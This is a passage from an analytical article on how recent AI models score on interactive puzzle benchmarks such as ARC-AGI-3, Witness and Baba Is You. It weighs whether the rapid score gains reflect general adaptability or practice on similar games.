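According to The Decoder, Kamradt replied that a single bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated regression. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it trailed far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-3 scoring rule may account for some of the difference, because the squaring and the extra weight on later levels magnify gains. Unless Witness is scored the same way, the same improvement in skill could look much smaller there.

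The results are more favourable on another puzzle game, Baba Is You, in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around the board. *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, by Migdał and Grabowski, reports that the two models solved almost all levels in the first two stages, though they took much longer than people. The game is seven years old and its solutions are easy to find online, but Migdał and Grabowski saw no sign in their runs that models knew them (*Kimi K3 is Open, Opus 5 is Good*). However, the rules of Baba Is You are written on the board, whereas players of ARC-AGI-3 have to discover them.

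Practice on similar games probably contributed to the rise from 0.5% to 99.9%, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The private games have little in common with the public ones, and models from two companies improved within months of each other. Both also improved on other games. OpenAI's experiment shows that a model with a single-digit official score already had some of the ability. This suggests that these models can adapt to unfamiliar games, though "unfamiliar" may mean a new combination of familiar mechanics.

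Ning expects interactive puzzles to follow the same course as programming, where models first mastered a few fixed benchmarks and then became useful for ordinary software as developers trained them on more and more cases. This is Amodei's argument about breadth again, and it is consistent with narrow early gains. If training on many types of puzzle eventually produces a general skill, models should need less and less preparation for each new type, and critics can fairly ask for evidence of this.

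The launch scores have not yet shown this. o3 scored 3.0% two months after ARC-AGI-2 appeared, and every model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. Models took about sixteen months to catch up on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six on ARC-AGI-3, but faster learning and more determined training would both shorten that time. ARC Prize says that Astra is not artificial general intelligence. It points out that all its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it is considering tests of open-ended invention. A better test of the scaling case would be a new format chosen without regard to whether current models fail at it, with models keeping their normal memory from the first day.
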